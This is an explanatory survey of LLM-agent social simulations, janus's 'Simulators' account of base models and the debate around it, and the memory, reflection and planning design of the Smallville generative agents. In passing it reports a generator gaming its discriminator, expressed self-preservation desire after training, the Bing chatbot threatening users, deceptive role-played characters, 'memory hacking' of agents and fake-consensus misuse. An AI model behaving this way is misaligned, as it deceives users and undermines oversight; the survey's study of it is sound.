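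In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) ran 30 simulations of the technology forum on Voat, a defunct site that resembled Reddit. Each simulation covered 30 days, and the team compared them with 30 real periods of the same length. The simulated users, like SimReddit's, had personas but no memory of their own. The numbers of users and new posts matched, but this is less impressive because the team had set the population and activity levels from the forum's own records. Threads were longer than the real ones. The same pairs of users also interacted again too rarely, which the team links partly to the missing memory.

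The simulation also got the distribution of toxicity wrong, although each message on its own could still have fooled a reader. Simulated opening posts were much more toxic than real ones, and simulated comments were less toxic, even though the team had deliberately chosen an uncensored model. A designer who trusted this forum would have assigned moderators to the posts when the real problem was in the comments.

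Comparing how the same change affects simulated and real people would provide better evidence. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) partly did this with 13,835 simulated users of X, each scrolling through feeds of 40 real posts. In unaltered feeds, 1.1% of the users' likes, comments and other actions involved news. Replacing two posts with news raised this to 7.6%, and replacing four raised it to 12%. An earlier experiment on real people also found that adding news increased attention to it, and by a similar amount for each extra bit of news, although it measured watching news rather than clicking on it.

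The simulation's most striking result has not been checked in this way. When the program put the two news items at or near the top of the feed, their share rose to 40.8%. Some of this increase may come from how a language model treats the beginning of a long text, since the simulated users received all 40 posts in a single prompt, though real people also favour the top of a feed. Li and colleagues recommend using such simulations to narrow down ideas before testing them on people, a modest extension of what SimReddit offered in 2022.

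A simulated forum that readers can't tell from a real one can also be misused. Bouleimen and colleagues warn that the same ability could fill genuine discussions with invented people who seem to agree with one another. The SimReddit test suggests that this would require little, since in 2022 it used a paragraph about the forum, ten sample members and a model that was already two years old.

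## The simulator account of language models, 2022 to 2023

On 2 September 2022, 25 days after Park and colleagues posted their SimReddit paper, a writer using the pseudonym janus published the essay *Simulators* on LessWrong. The forum hosted much of the early debate about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. SimReddit's creators had used a base model to generate a forum for designers. Janus asked what kind of thing a base model is, and thought alignment researchers lacked a category for it.

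The essay grew out of janus's long use of base models. In most published research on GPT-3, researchers asked it questions and graded its answers, whereas janus mostly had it continue single texts, for up to hundreds of pages. Janus recalls arriving at the word "simulator" through this experience rather than choosing it deliberately. GPT-3 wrote some passages of the essay from an outline that janus put in the prompt.

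### A rule and what happens under it

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off. One fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Certain starting patterns produce a glider, a small shape that moves across the grid until it runs into something, and this movement is a property of the glider rather than of the rule.

Janus calls a language model a simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra. In this account, the model is like the rule in Conway's Game of Life, applied again each time the text grows by a token, and a character is like a glider, a pattern that lasts for a while. Simulacra needn't be people, since a storm in a story counts too, and several can exist at once or vanish when the scene changes.

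The distinction between a simulator and what it simulates affects how to read a test result. It would be a mistake to treat a student's exam as a test of the laws of physics, even though those laws govern the student's movements. Janus thought people made roughly this mistake when they judged what GPT-3 knew from one answer, since a different prompt would have made it simulate a different test-taker. In one case janus cites, presenting a list-sorting task as Python code raised GPT-3's accuracy by 400%.

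The comparison with physics is limited, as janus admits, because a trained model contains many facts whatever the prompt, while the laws of physics contain no facts about events such as the French Revolution. Still, a bad score from one prompt is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

### Why the old categories did not fit

Before GPT-3, writers on alignment sorted the powerful AI systems they imagined into a few types, several of them familiar from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Janus discussed four of these types: agents, oracles, genies and tools.

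An oracle gives true answers. A base model that receives a question predicts what text would come next, which may be a wrong answer from somebody who doesn't know, or the next five questions of the same quiz. Its training favours realism over truth, and a model that could write only true sentences would be hopeless at fiction. A genie carries out commands, and a tool does one specialised job, as Google Maps does. A suitable prompt can get either kind of behaviour from a base model, but its training aims at neither. (Janus did count InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, as an example of genie behaviour.)

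The agent category mattered most, because the main arguments for AI catastrophe were about agents. An agent chooses actions to advance a goal. Janus argued against calling GPT-3 an agent whose goal is to predict text, on the grounds that such an agent should try to make text easier to predict, to improve itself, and to avoid being shut down, and that nothing in GPT-3's training encourages any of this. During training, the model receives text that people wrote and assigns probabilities to each possible next token, and the training software adjusts it to give the actual next token a higher probability. The model never writes anything, and its predictions don't affect which text it receives, so training can't reward it for steering the text.

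By contrast, a system that is scored on its own output during training can avoid what it does badly. Janus mentions an image generator trained to fool a second network, which was trained to tell real anime pictures from fakes. The generator drew characters in poses that hid their hands, because this was easier than learning to draw hands.

Janus also tried the new category on GPT-3, using a prompt that defined the four older types and then gave the heading "Simulators". The model's continuation described a system that aims only at realism but may produce agents, oracles and the other types in the process. This exercise tested whether the name was clear and gave no evidence that the account is true.

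### One model, opposite goals

The orthogonality thesis in alignment research holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Janus added a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict "can simulate agents who optimize toward any objectives, with any degree of optimality", up to the limit of the model's own ability.

When a base model continues a story in which a landlord and a tenant argue over a deposit, it writes both characters, and its training did not reward it for making either one win. If the opening paragraphs show a tenant who gives in easily, an accurate continuation has the tenant give in, even if the model could have written a brilliant legal argument. A better model would portray the tenant's weakness more convincingly. SimReddit relied on the same property whenever GPT-3 wrote both a troll and the troll's target.

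On Janus's account, a model can get better at prediction without the model or its characters getting better at pursuing goals. Janus did not conclude that such models are harmless, since a simulated character that schemes can do real damage if it has access to real tools. The thesis explicitly assumes that training has produced a system that only predicts, and Janus left open whether this would be true of powerful models.

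### Who used the word first

*Social Simulacra*, the Stanford paper, appeared less than a month before janus's essay. It cites nothing by janus or by Jean Baudrillard, the French philosopher whose book *Simulacra and Simulation* janus quotes. The essay mentions *Social Simulacra* once, in a line marked as a later edit, where janus calls it the first published work they had seen that treats GPT as a simulator.

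The ideas behind the essay are older than either text. In the comments on *Simulators*, a reader identified janus as two people, Laria and Kyle. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell (2021) had described GPT-3 as a generator of multiverses, because each possible next word leads to a different continuation. They had also built a writing interface for exploring the branches. A forum post, *Link to "Language models are multiverse generators"*, credits janus with a blog essay on the same idea and with Loom, a tool for navigating such a tree of texts. In *Language Ex Machina*, janus says that generating the branches of one such document helped form many of the ideas in the simulator essays. The 2021 paper came out 18 months before the Stanford paper, but it doesn't use the word "simulacra".

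Influence could also have run the other way, though Park and colleagues don't cite Reynolds and McDonell's paper. Reynolds and McDonell presented it at a workshop of the 2021 conference on Intelligent User Interfaces, a venue for human-computer interaction research, so the Stanford team might have come across it. SimReddit even has a function called Multiverse, but that is an obvious name for a button that shows how else a conversation might have gone.

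The two groups very probably reached the underlying idea separately. They probably also chose the word separately, though this is not proven. Janus had 25 days to see the Stanford paper before publishing, and the later edit crediting it doesn't show when janus first read it. A dated draft from before August 2022 containing "simulacra" would settle whether janus chose the word independently. Such a draft may well exist, since janus says the essay appeared more than a year after the decision to write it.

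Park and colleagues use "simulacrum" differently from janus. For them, a social simulacrum is a whole populated community, such as the forum generated for a designer. In a comment on the essay, janus reserved "simulation" for a world and "simulacrum" for a thing within one. By that usage, a SimReddit forum is a simulation and the troll is one of its simulacra. The Stanford team also didn't need a special word for the language model, which was a component supplied by OpenAI, whereas janus's argument depends on distinguishing the model from the character.

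Janus liked the words "simulator" and "simulacra" partly because they don't suggest that the model itself has a personality. When a reader proposed "speculator" and "speculations" instead, janus answered that "speculator" would suggest that it does, which people are already too inclined to believe.

### Into academic print

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) brought the account to a wider academic audience. It was posted in May 2023 and later published in *Nature*. Murray Shanahan worked at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and at Imperial College London. Janus later expressed surprise that *Nature* had accepted the paper, since neither it nor the essay made the kind of claim that academics usually consider substantial.

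"Role play with large language models" is mainly about how to describe chatbots without treating them as people. A chatbot that uses a base model starts from a hidden prompt containing a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue. The model continues the script, so one can say that it plays the assistant. Shanahan and colleagues think it is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who, as is usual, has studied one part in advance, because the opening lines fit many characters and each further line rules some of them out.

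They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has picked one, but a chatbot that says this usually hasn't. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. Software can change this by having the model write an object down in a hidden note. Smallville's stored memories serve a similar purpose for its residents.

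The character is like the object. Shanahan and colleagues call the spread of characters that fit the text so far a superposition, by which they mean a probability distribution. One way to describe the narrowing is Bayes' rule:

p(character, given the text) is proportional to p(character) × p(text, given the character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop assistant's first lines suggest a 70% chance that the character is a helpful clerk, 25% a bored clerk and 5% a swindler. The next line is a strange remark about paying in cash, which a helpful clerk would make 1% of the time, a bored clerk 5% and a swindler 40%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each character gives 0.007, 0.0125 and 0.02, so the swindler is now the most likely, at 51% of the total. This may be how a conversation can shift into a role that nobody requested. Shanahan and colleagues discuss such a case, in which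 the early Bing chatbot threatened users and declared love to them, and point out that the internet contains many examples of rejected lovers and rogue computers for a model to draw on. They take no position on whether anything inside the network corresponds to these separate characters.

Janus generally used "simulator" for the trained model, but the later paper defines it more carefully as the base model together with the sampling step and a suitable user interface. The model alone only gives probabilities, and no character appears until something samples tokens and feeds them back to the model.

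They are more cautious about attributing beliefs to chatbots than people usually are. They hold that the simulator has no beliefs or goals, not even pretended ones, and that a character only appears to have them. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might tell a user that France are the champions. They describe the chatbot as playing an honest, well-informed person from 2018, and say it is neither lying nor literally holding a mistaken belief.

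Shanahan and colleagues suggest ways to tell these cases apart by observing a chatbot's replies. If the chatbot is making things up, regenerating the reply will produce answers that differ widely in meaning. If it has learned a falsehood, the same wrong answer should keep coming back. A character who deceives on purpose may also be consistent, but will tell different people different things. They imagine a dishonest car dealer who lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Someone who plays both buyers can detect the deception.

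They also do not treat role-play as reassuring. If a chatbot tricks someone into sending money, that person has lost the money whether or not there was anyone behind the character it was playing.

Shanahan and colleagues cite *Simulators* and the 2021 multiverse paper, but not *Social Simulacra* or *Generative Agents*, which had come out a month earlier. So by the middle of 2023, two bodies of work were using the same unusual noun, "simulacra", for characters made by language models, and the paper that brought janus's account to a leading journal did not connect it to the engineering work.

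Jacob Andreas, who worked in natural language processing, had meanwhile reached a related view: that a model writes as the likely author of the text so far would. His paper *Language Models as Agent Models*, from the end of 2022, focused more than janus did on what happens inside the network.

### Predictors that may not simulate anything

The main objection to *Simulators* is that a model can predict text without simulating whatever produced it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, made this case in a post called *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. The internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it, with lines such as 8,633, 89, 97. The writer could start with the primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8,633, which is much harder and for large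 numbers practically impossible. Imitating the writer's steps wouldn't help, because the writer started with the primes.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, drew on this argument in a critical review of janus's essay. He thought it unlikely that a model predicts mostly by simulating somebody's mind step by step. Even human actors don't work that way. They read up on the period, worry about a difficult scene, and solve problems with their own knowledge before fitting the solution to the character.

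Habryka also blamed the essay for bad forecasts. Some readers had concluded that language models could never outperform the people they imitate, but models later did so on various tasks. Janus had denied that such a limit existed, arguing that a model that can predict everyone may know more than any single writer. But the essay's main example, Decision Transformer, was a poor one. This game-playing model had supposedly reached top results after training on random play. A researcher who had run experiments of this kind replied that with only random data it achieved 4% of the performance it reached with expert data.

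Janus's defenders answered that the essay makes almost no claim about a model's internals. On their reading, the text is the thing being simulated, each step of the simulation adds one token, and how the network arrives at that token is a separate question. Habryka replied that this made the claim nearly empty, since AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also works through a game state by state and would therefore count as a simulator. One defender pointed out that nobody can give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and have it carry on like Carlsen, because its training always pushes it towards the winning move, while a base model's training pushes it towards whatever the particular writer would do.

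Given that answer, one can still guess how a base model will continue a text by asking what sort of person or process most likely produced the text so far, and what they would produce next. This rule of thumb is useful, but it fails for prime factors and becomes less reliable when the text requires more knowledge than any one person has. Another critic complained that "it was simulating someone who would say that" explains very little about why a model said something. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the rule of thumb, which predicts behaviour without explaining the mechanism.

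Experiments have to settle what goes on inside a language model, and Andreas's experiment with an invented encyclopedia provides a little evidence. The small network in it tracked who was supposed to be writing. That is more than janus's defenders needed to claim, but it does not come close to showing that the network contained a working copy of a mind.

Janus later called the essay's claims mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and attributed much of the disagreement to misreading. The word "simulator" must have caused some of that misreading. Most people who hear that a program simulates the weather assume that it calculates how the air moves, and a reader who took "simulator" in that sense would think the essay made the claim that Habryka attacked.

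### What later training changes

The argument that a base model has no goals depends on the model never being scored in training on text it wrote itself. Reinforcement learning changes this by rewarding the model for whole replies it wrote, usually with scores from a second model trained on human ratings. The model can then be rewarded for influencing how a conversation goes, as the image generator was rewarded for hiding the hands.

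Janus discussed this in the comments, pointing to a mathematical result about a common version of the method, in which a penalty β keeps the new model close to the base model. If training went on until it could improve no further, the result would be:

p_new(reply) is proportional to p_base(reply) × exp(score/β)

When β is 1, this has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the score acting as evidence about what kind of text this is. Training then does what a well-chosen prompt might do, and the simulator account still holds. But janus noted that developers used far smaller penalties, such as 0.001, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence a thousand times. Suppose a base model is equally likely to give a polite reply or a rude one, and the polite reply scores 0.01 higher. With β at 1, the polite reply's chance rises from 50% to 50.2%. With β at 0.001, the odds in its favour are about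 22,000 to 1. In practice, training stops well short of the best possible score, so the formula doesn't fully describe the resulting model. Janus complained that tuned models lose much of the variety that makes a base model worth exploring.

Shanahan and colleagues restrict their account to base models. They say that the effect of reinforcement learning on it is unclear, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may begin to break down. They still prefer to describe tuned chatbots as role-playing. One reason is that Ethan Perez and others had found that some of this training made models express more desire for self-preservation, and Shanahan and colleagues didn't want readers to take such statements literally.

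*The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2026, takes a middle position. It argues that later training mostly refines one character, the Assistant. If so, a modern chatbot is still a simulator, but one that plays the same part almost all the time. Alternatively, enough reinforcement learning might give the network aims that belong to no character. The reasoning in *Simulators* can't rule this out because it concerns models without such training. That reasoning covers the base model behind SimReddit, but the residents of Smallville ran on a tuned model.

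## How the 2023 generative agents remember, reflect and plan

The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, which kept no information between calls and could process only about 4,000 tokens at a time. The software around the model therefore had to keep an agent such as Isabella Rodriguez the same character from day to day.

Park and colleagues' software runs a loop at every time step. It describes what a resident can see in plain sentences and stores them in the memory stream, a time-stamped list of such sentences. It then retrieves older sentences relevant to the situation, prompts the model for the resident's next action, and stores the result. Two slower processes, reflection and planning, also read from and write to the memory stream.

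### A paragraph cut at the semicolons

Each resident starts as one paragraph written by a person. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, and also covers his family, his neighbours and his friend Tom Moreno, who likes to discuss local politics with him. The software splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each piece as a separate memory. John's good opinion of his neighbour Sam Moore is therefore stored in the memory stream in the same form as anything he sees later.

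Each record in the memory stream holds a sentence and the times when the record was created and last retrieved. Most records are observations, events the resident perceives. Isabella might observe that she is setting out pastries, that Maria Lopez is studying for a chemistry test over coffee, and that the refrigerator is empty.

John's personality can change because most of it exists only as memories. Many prompts begin with a short description of the resident, which the software rebuilds at intervals. For John, the software searches his memory stream for his core characteristics, his current occupation and how he feels about his recent progress in life, and the model summarises the results of each search. Only his name, age and a few listed traits are copied in unchanged. As John gains new memories, the original paragraph makes up a smaller share of the material used to write the description.

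### The retrieval score

An agent soon has more memories than a prompt can hold, and summarising them all worked badly. When Park and colleagues asked Isabella what she was passionate about, the summary led to an answer about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. When the model was given a few well-chosen memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and about her Valentine's Day party. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a related problem called summarisation drift, in which each round of condensing loses some rare details until only a generic history is left. This is bad for an assistant and probably worse for a character, because rare details distinguish her from the other characters.

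The software therefore gives every memory a score made of three parts. The first is recency, where h is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory:

recency = 0.995^h

Each retrieval sets h back to zero, so a memory that comes up often tends to keep coming up.

The second part is importance, which the model rates when the software creates a memory. The rating measures how poignant the event is, from 1 for something like brushing teeth to 10 for a break-up or a college acceptance. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.

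The third part, relevance, compares the memory with a query, a sentence about the current situation. It uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from pieces of text so that similar meanings give similar lists. If a and b are the two lists, treated as arrows, relevance is the cosine of the angle between them:

relevance = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity between a memory's embedding vector and that of the current situation is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a student is discussing what to study for a chemistry test, a memory about the teacher should score higher than one about breakfast.

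The three parts have different ranges, so the software rescales each one across all the memories it is comparing:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

It then adds the three scaled values with equal weight and puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt, as many as fit.

Suppose Maria asks Isabella how the party is coming along, and Isabella has only three memories, last retrieved 2, 24 and 48 hours ago. The memories, ratings and similarities are invented for this example. Each cell shows the raw value and then the scaled one.

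| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella makes an espresso (2 hours) | 0.990 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.74 → 0 | 1.00 |
| Isabella and Maria discuss decorations (24 hours) | 0.887 → 0.49 | 5 → 0.5 | 0.86 → 1 | 1.99 |
| Isabella decides to hold the party at five (48 hours) | 0.786 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 1.83 |

The memory of the decorations ranks first. If the prompt had room for only one memory, Isabella would talk about streamers and might get the time of her own party wrong. Without rescaling, the decision would rank above the decorations, with 2.43 against 2.25 when the raw values are added and importance is divided by ten. Raw recency takes about 138 hours to fall by half, so it differs little between memories in a two-day simulation, but rescaling stretches any difference to the full range from 0 to 1.

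The order can also depend on a memory unrelated to the party. If there is a fourth memory, as trivial and irrelevant as the espresso, that the software last retrieved 30 days ago, its raw recency of 0.027 becomes the new zero. The scaled recency of the decorations rises to 0.89 and that of the decision to 0.79, so the decision now ranks first, with a score of 2.62 to the decorations' 2.39. Smallville ran for only two days, but a simulation that ran for months would nearly always contain such a memory, and everything from the past few days would count as almost equally recent.

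Anyone rebuilding the formula also needs a rule for when the highest and lowest values are the same, to avoid dividing by zero. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a library for building simulations with language models, follows the Stanford code and gives every memory 0.5 in that case. The library's version doesn't yet include relevance. On recency and importance alone, Isabella's three memories would score 1.00, 0.99 and 1.00, so the memory about an espresso would score almost the same as the one about the party.

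### Later work on the score

Park and colleagues gave the three parts of the retrieval score equal weights. They reported no comparison with other weights and listed tuning the three parts as future work. Even so, Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, observe that most retrieval-based memories for AI agents still use the scheme, and that nearly all later work has refined or replaced one part of it.

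The importance rating is the easiest part to criticise. An empty refrigerator probably rates a 1 or a 2 when Isabella notices it, but it matters much more an hour before her guests arrive. *MEMOIR* (2026) points out that the rating never changes after the software stores the memory, and proposes updating it based on how the memory is used later. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) learns the weights from data and also uses the same score to decide what to store and what to forget. On a benchmark of long chat histories, the learned weights favoured memories that were reliable or concerned the self, though a coding assistant might need quite different weights.

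Embeddings alone may be too imprecise for judging which memories are relevant. When Sheverev and colleagues tested memory systems on collections of scientific papers, adding ordinary keyword matching produced the biggest single improvement, especially in a collection full of distinctive names. Names matter in Smallville too, because an embedding could easily place memories of two neighbours' breakfasts close together.

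*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) tried an adapted version of the score on agents that write code, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. (Those weights would rank Isabella's decision above the decorations, by 4.5 to 4.2.) Over the eight tasks that the agent finished under every method, using the score led to no statistically significant reduction in how often the agent repeated an earlier action, compared with dropping the oldest material first. Rating importance took 285 calls to the model, on top of 198 for the work itself.

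Eight tasks are too few to rule out a benefit, and the test didn't measure whether the code worked. Poignancy is also an unusual criterion for a software project. But the extra calls would be just as necessary in a simulated town, where the software requests a rating for every observation, even of a pastry or an empty desk.

### Reflection

Even with good retrieval, an agent that has only observations draws shallow conclusions. Park and colleagues asked one agent, a sociology student named Klaus Mueller, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. He chose Wolfgang, a neighbour in his dormitory, because he had run into him most often, though only in passing.

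A reflection is a more general statement that the model infers from a resident's memories and that the software adds to the stream. The procedure has four steps:

1. The software adds up the importance ratings of the latest events the resident has perceived. When the sum passes 150, it begins a reflection.
2. It gives the model the 100 most recent memories and asks for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer. For Klaus, one question was what he is passionate about, and another was what his relationship with Maria is.
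3. It uses each question as a query and retrieves the memories that score highest, including any earlier reflections.
4. It numbers those memories and asks for five high-level insights, each citing the statements behind it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, because of statements 1, 2, 8 and 15. The software stores each insight with links to its evidence.

Residents reflected two or three times a day. They reflected more on dramatic days than on dull ones, since 19 events rated 8 were enough to pass the threshold, compared with 76 events rated 2. If every event were rated 1, reflection would start only after 151 events, and at least 51 of them would be too old to appear in the second step. The third step could still retrieve them, but only if more recent events prompted a question about them.

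Reflection adds to the stream the statement that Klaus is passionate about research. Maria also works hard on her research, in a different field, so the model can infer that the two share an interest, and Klaus now chooses Maria. One reflection can serve as evidence for another, so the statements form a tree, with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract ideas above.

Klaus's choice of Maria illustrates the mechanism, but he doesn't always choose her. In a sample interview that Park and colleagues printed, he answers nearly the same question by picking a third student, Ayesha Khan, again because of their conversations about research.

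Reflection probably helps in part because it makes the later search easier. No single observation states what Klaus cares about, so a question about his passions matches many memories weakly. Once the memory stream contains a reflection that answers the question, the software can find it.

The citations let a researcher trace a strange belief to its sources, but the architecture doesn't check whether those sources support the belief. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, warns that reflection based only on a model's own knowledge can become inconsistent with the facts. A mistaken reflection can do more damage than a mistaken observation, because later reflections may build on it.

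*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that memories became less useful as a model kept consolidating them, though the evidence comes from agents doing tasks such as simulated shopping. The same experiences could also produce different lessons depending on their order and grouping. Putting the raw records in the prompt was competitive with having the model write lessons from them. Smallville avoids part of this problem because it adds reflections alongside the observations instead of replacing them, but the two still compete for the same space in the prompt.

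Developers still use reflection. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) treats Smallville's procedure as the standard way to turn raw episodes into reusable knowledge, and describes newer systems that do this before anyone asks a question, so that the same processing can serve many later questions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a similar commercial feature called dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and curates its memories.

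A Smallville reflection lists its evidence, but its retrieval score doesn't account for whether that evidence is a week of observations or one stray remark. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a system that counts how many times an agent has independently arrived at each insight, a refinement that would suit simulated people particularly well.

### Planning a day

Klaus ate lunch three times because the model was asked repeatedly what he should do at that moment. Park and colleagues instead have the model plan the whole day first and then fill in the details.

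The first prompt contains the resident's description and a summary of the previous day. For Eddy Lin, John's son and a music student, it ends with the date, a phrase introducing his plan for the day and the number 1, so that the model will complete the list. SimReddit prompted its model in much the same way, with an unfinished web page. The model then plans the day in five to eight blocks. Eddy's plan is to get up at eight, go to classes from ten, work on his composition from one to five, have dinner at half past five, and finish his homework before going to bed by eleven.

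The software stores this outline and has the model divide each block into hours. Eddy starts brainstorming at 1:00 and takes a break at 4:00 before polishing the piece. Another prompt divides the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At 4:00 he has a snack, at 4:05 he takes a short walk, and at 4:50 he tidies his workspace. Each entry in a plan has a place, a starting time and a duration. The software fills in the fine details only for the near future, since something will probably change the plan before evening.

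The finer levels are meant to make the agent's behavior believable. If the plan were only "paint for four hours", an artist would be motionless for the whole afternoon, whereas a believable artist gathers materials, mixes paint, takes breaks and cleans up. With a plan, Klaus has lunch at Hobbs Cafe at noon, works on his paper in the library at one, and goes for a walk in the park at three.

A good memory alone could prevent some of the repeated lunches, but it helps less with appointments. Isabella's guests heard about the party up to two days ahead, and for a guest to arrive at five o'clock, the model had to set that time aside before it filled the afternoon with something else. The software stores plans in the memory stream alongside observations and reflections, so it can retrieve all three together when a resident has to decide what to do.

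### Reacting and talking

At each time step, a server sends the software a list of the people and objects within a resident's visual range. The software stores these as observations and uses the model to determine whether the resident should continue with the plan or react. Residents usually have no reason to react, as when a painter sees her own easel.

In one example, John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The software searches John's memories twice, once for his relationship with Eddy and once for what Eddy is doing. The model condenses the results into a few sentences: Eddy is his son, is writing a piece of music for a class, and likes to walk when he is thinking about music. The next prompt combines these sentences with John's description, the time, his current activity, the new observation and a question about whether and how he should react. The model's response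 is that he should ask Eddy about the composition. The software then prompts the model to rewrite John's plan from that minute onwards.

If an agent reacts by speaking to someone, the model writes the opening line from the same material. John's greeting becomes an observation for Eddy, and the software retrieves Eddy's memories of his father before the model writes a reply. The two agents take turns until one ends the conversation, and each prompt includes the dialogue so far. The same model writes both agents' lines, drawing on each agent's own memory stream.

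Unlike the members of SimReddit, the agents also keep records of their conversations. One morning Eddy tells John about a composition that is due that week. After Eddy leaves, John's wife, Mei, gets up and asks about him, and John tells her about the composition. News of Isabella's party spread in the same way.

The memory stream doesn't record whether a sentence is true. Park and colleagues warn of "memory hacking", in which someone uses a carefully written conversation to convince a resident of an event that never happened. The stream also has no mechanism for replacing an old opinion with a new one. In one published conversation, Tom Moreno tells Isabella that Sam Moore, who is running for mayor, is out of touch with the community. In another, he tells John that Sam has been working hard in the community. Tom may have changed his mind, or the conversations may come from different runs.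 Either way, a stream that held both views wouldn't mark either as out of date, and the newer one would score only slightly higher on recency.

### The tree of places

When a language model writes that Eddy takes a walk, the game still needs a location to move his figure to. Park and colleagues store Smallville as a tree. The town is the root, buildings and other areas branch from it, rooms branch from the buildings, and objects such as beds and stoves are the leaves. The software can turn any branch into a sentence, so a stove listed under a kitchen becomes "there is a stove in the kitchen".

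Each resident has a partial copy of this tree. It starts with their home, their workplace and the shops they often visit, and grows as they explore. Each area in the copy updates only while the resident is there. If Isabella leaves her stove off and somebody turns it on while she is out, her copy will still list it as off until she returns.

To find a place for Eddy's walk, the software lists the areas he knows and prompts the model to choose one, with an instruction to stay in the current area if the activity can be done there. The model chooses the family's house. The software then prompts the model again with the parts of the house, and the model chooses the garden. The software continues down the tree until it reaches a place with no smaller parts listed. An ordinary route-finding program then walks the figure there.

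The language model also determines how objects change. When Isabella makes an espresso, the software prompts the model for the effect on the coffee machine, whose state changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". The server keeps each resident's position, activity and the object they are using in a structured data file, which it updates at every step. Another prompt turns each activity into a couple of emojis, which appear above the resident's head.

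Because much of the town is represented as text, a user can change it by typing. If the user sets Isabella's stove to "burning", she turns it off and cooks breakfast again. If the user sets her shower to leaking, she fetches tools. A user can also walk around as a resident or a newcomer, or take on a stated role and talk to an agent. When a user in the role of a reporter asks John about the election, he answers as he might answer any stranger.

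The user gives a resident an order by speaking as the resident's "inner voice". When John's inner voice told him to run against Sam in an election, he decided to run and told his wife and son. The label makes the model more likely to treat the sentence as a directive, but it doesn't guarantee that the resident will obey, and the rest of the prompt also affects what the resident does.

### What longer context windows changed

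Park and colleagues expected memory, reflection and planning to remain the basis of generative agents as language models improved. Their agents retrieved only some memories at a time, partly because the full memory stream didn't fit in the model's context window.

A resident's memories from a simulation as short as theirs would now fit in a single prompt. Residents reflect once for every 150 points of importance, so one that reflects three times a day accumulates fewer than 600 points. Since every event rates at least 1, it perceives at most about 600 events a day. At 20 tokens each, that is 12,000 tokens, about three times what the 2023 model could take in. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of a million tokens for a model the company released in September, enough for more than 80 such days. Plans and conversations would reduce that number, but two days would still fit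 easily. A simulation of that length no longer needs to limit the first step of reflection to 100 memories, or to drop a memory just because the prompt is full.

Giving a model the full conversation history can now be more accurate than relying on a memory system. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared a model that read complete histories with a system that extracted short facts and retrieved up to 20 of them per question. The model with the full history scored 92.9% and 82.4% on two recall tests, while the memory system scored 57.7% and 49.0%. The gap was smaller, 69.8% to 62.5%, on a test of staying consistent about a person's habits and preferences, which is closer to what a simulated character needs.

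These results mainly count against systems that discard the original text. The extraction step reduced histories of about 101,600 tokens to an average of 2,909. Smallville's agents keep every observation, so a later search can still find a detail that an earlier one missed.

Retrieval is still cheaper over many calls. In the same study, with a history of 100,000 tokens, the memory system became cheaper than rereading the history after about ten questions, even with a 90% discount for repeated text. A Smallville resident could use ten calls by the end of breakfast, because separate prompts handle the day's outline, the hourly and minute-by-minute plans, the place, the state of each object and the importance of each event. Park and colleagues spent thousands of dollars simulating 25 residents for two days, even with short prompts.

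The Smallville team's worry about distraction also still holds. Sheverev and colleagues point to evidence that models use the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle. They also cite systems that recalled facts almost perfectly when asked directly but scored only 40–60% when they had to use those facts in a larger task. The second finding applies to retrieval too, because Tom can have the party in his memory, and even in his prompt, and still plan something else for five o'clock.

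Notes remain useful even to models with very long context windows. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that letting Claude Fable 5 keep notes in files improved its play at the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it had improved Claude Opus 4.8's. This suggests that better models can get more out of written conclusions, which reflection relies on, although a card game is very different from a simulated town.

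Besides keeping prompts short, separate memory streams limit what each resident knows. All 25 residents share one model, so news of the party can spread only if each prompt leaves out what that resident hasn't heard. The whole town's history would fit in one prompt in a modern context window, but the model would then have to track which parts of it each resident knows.

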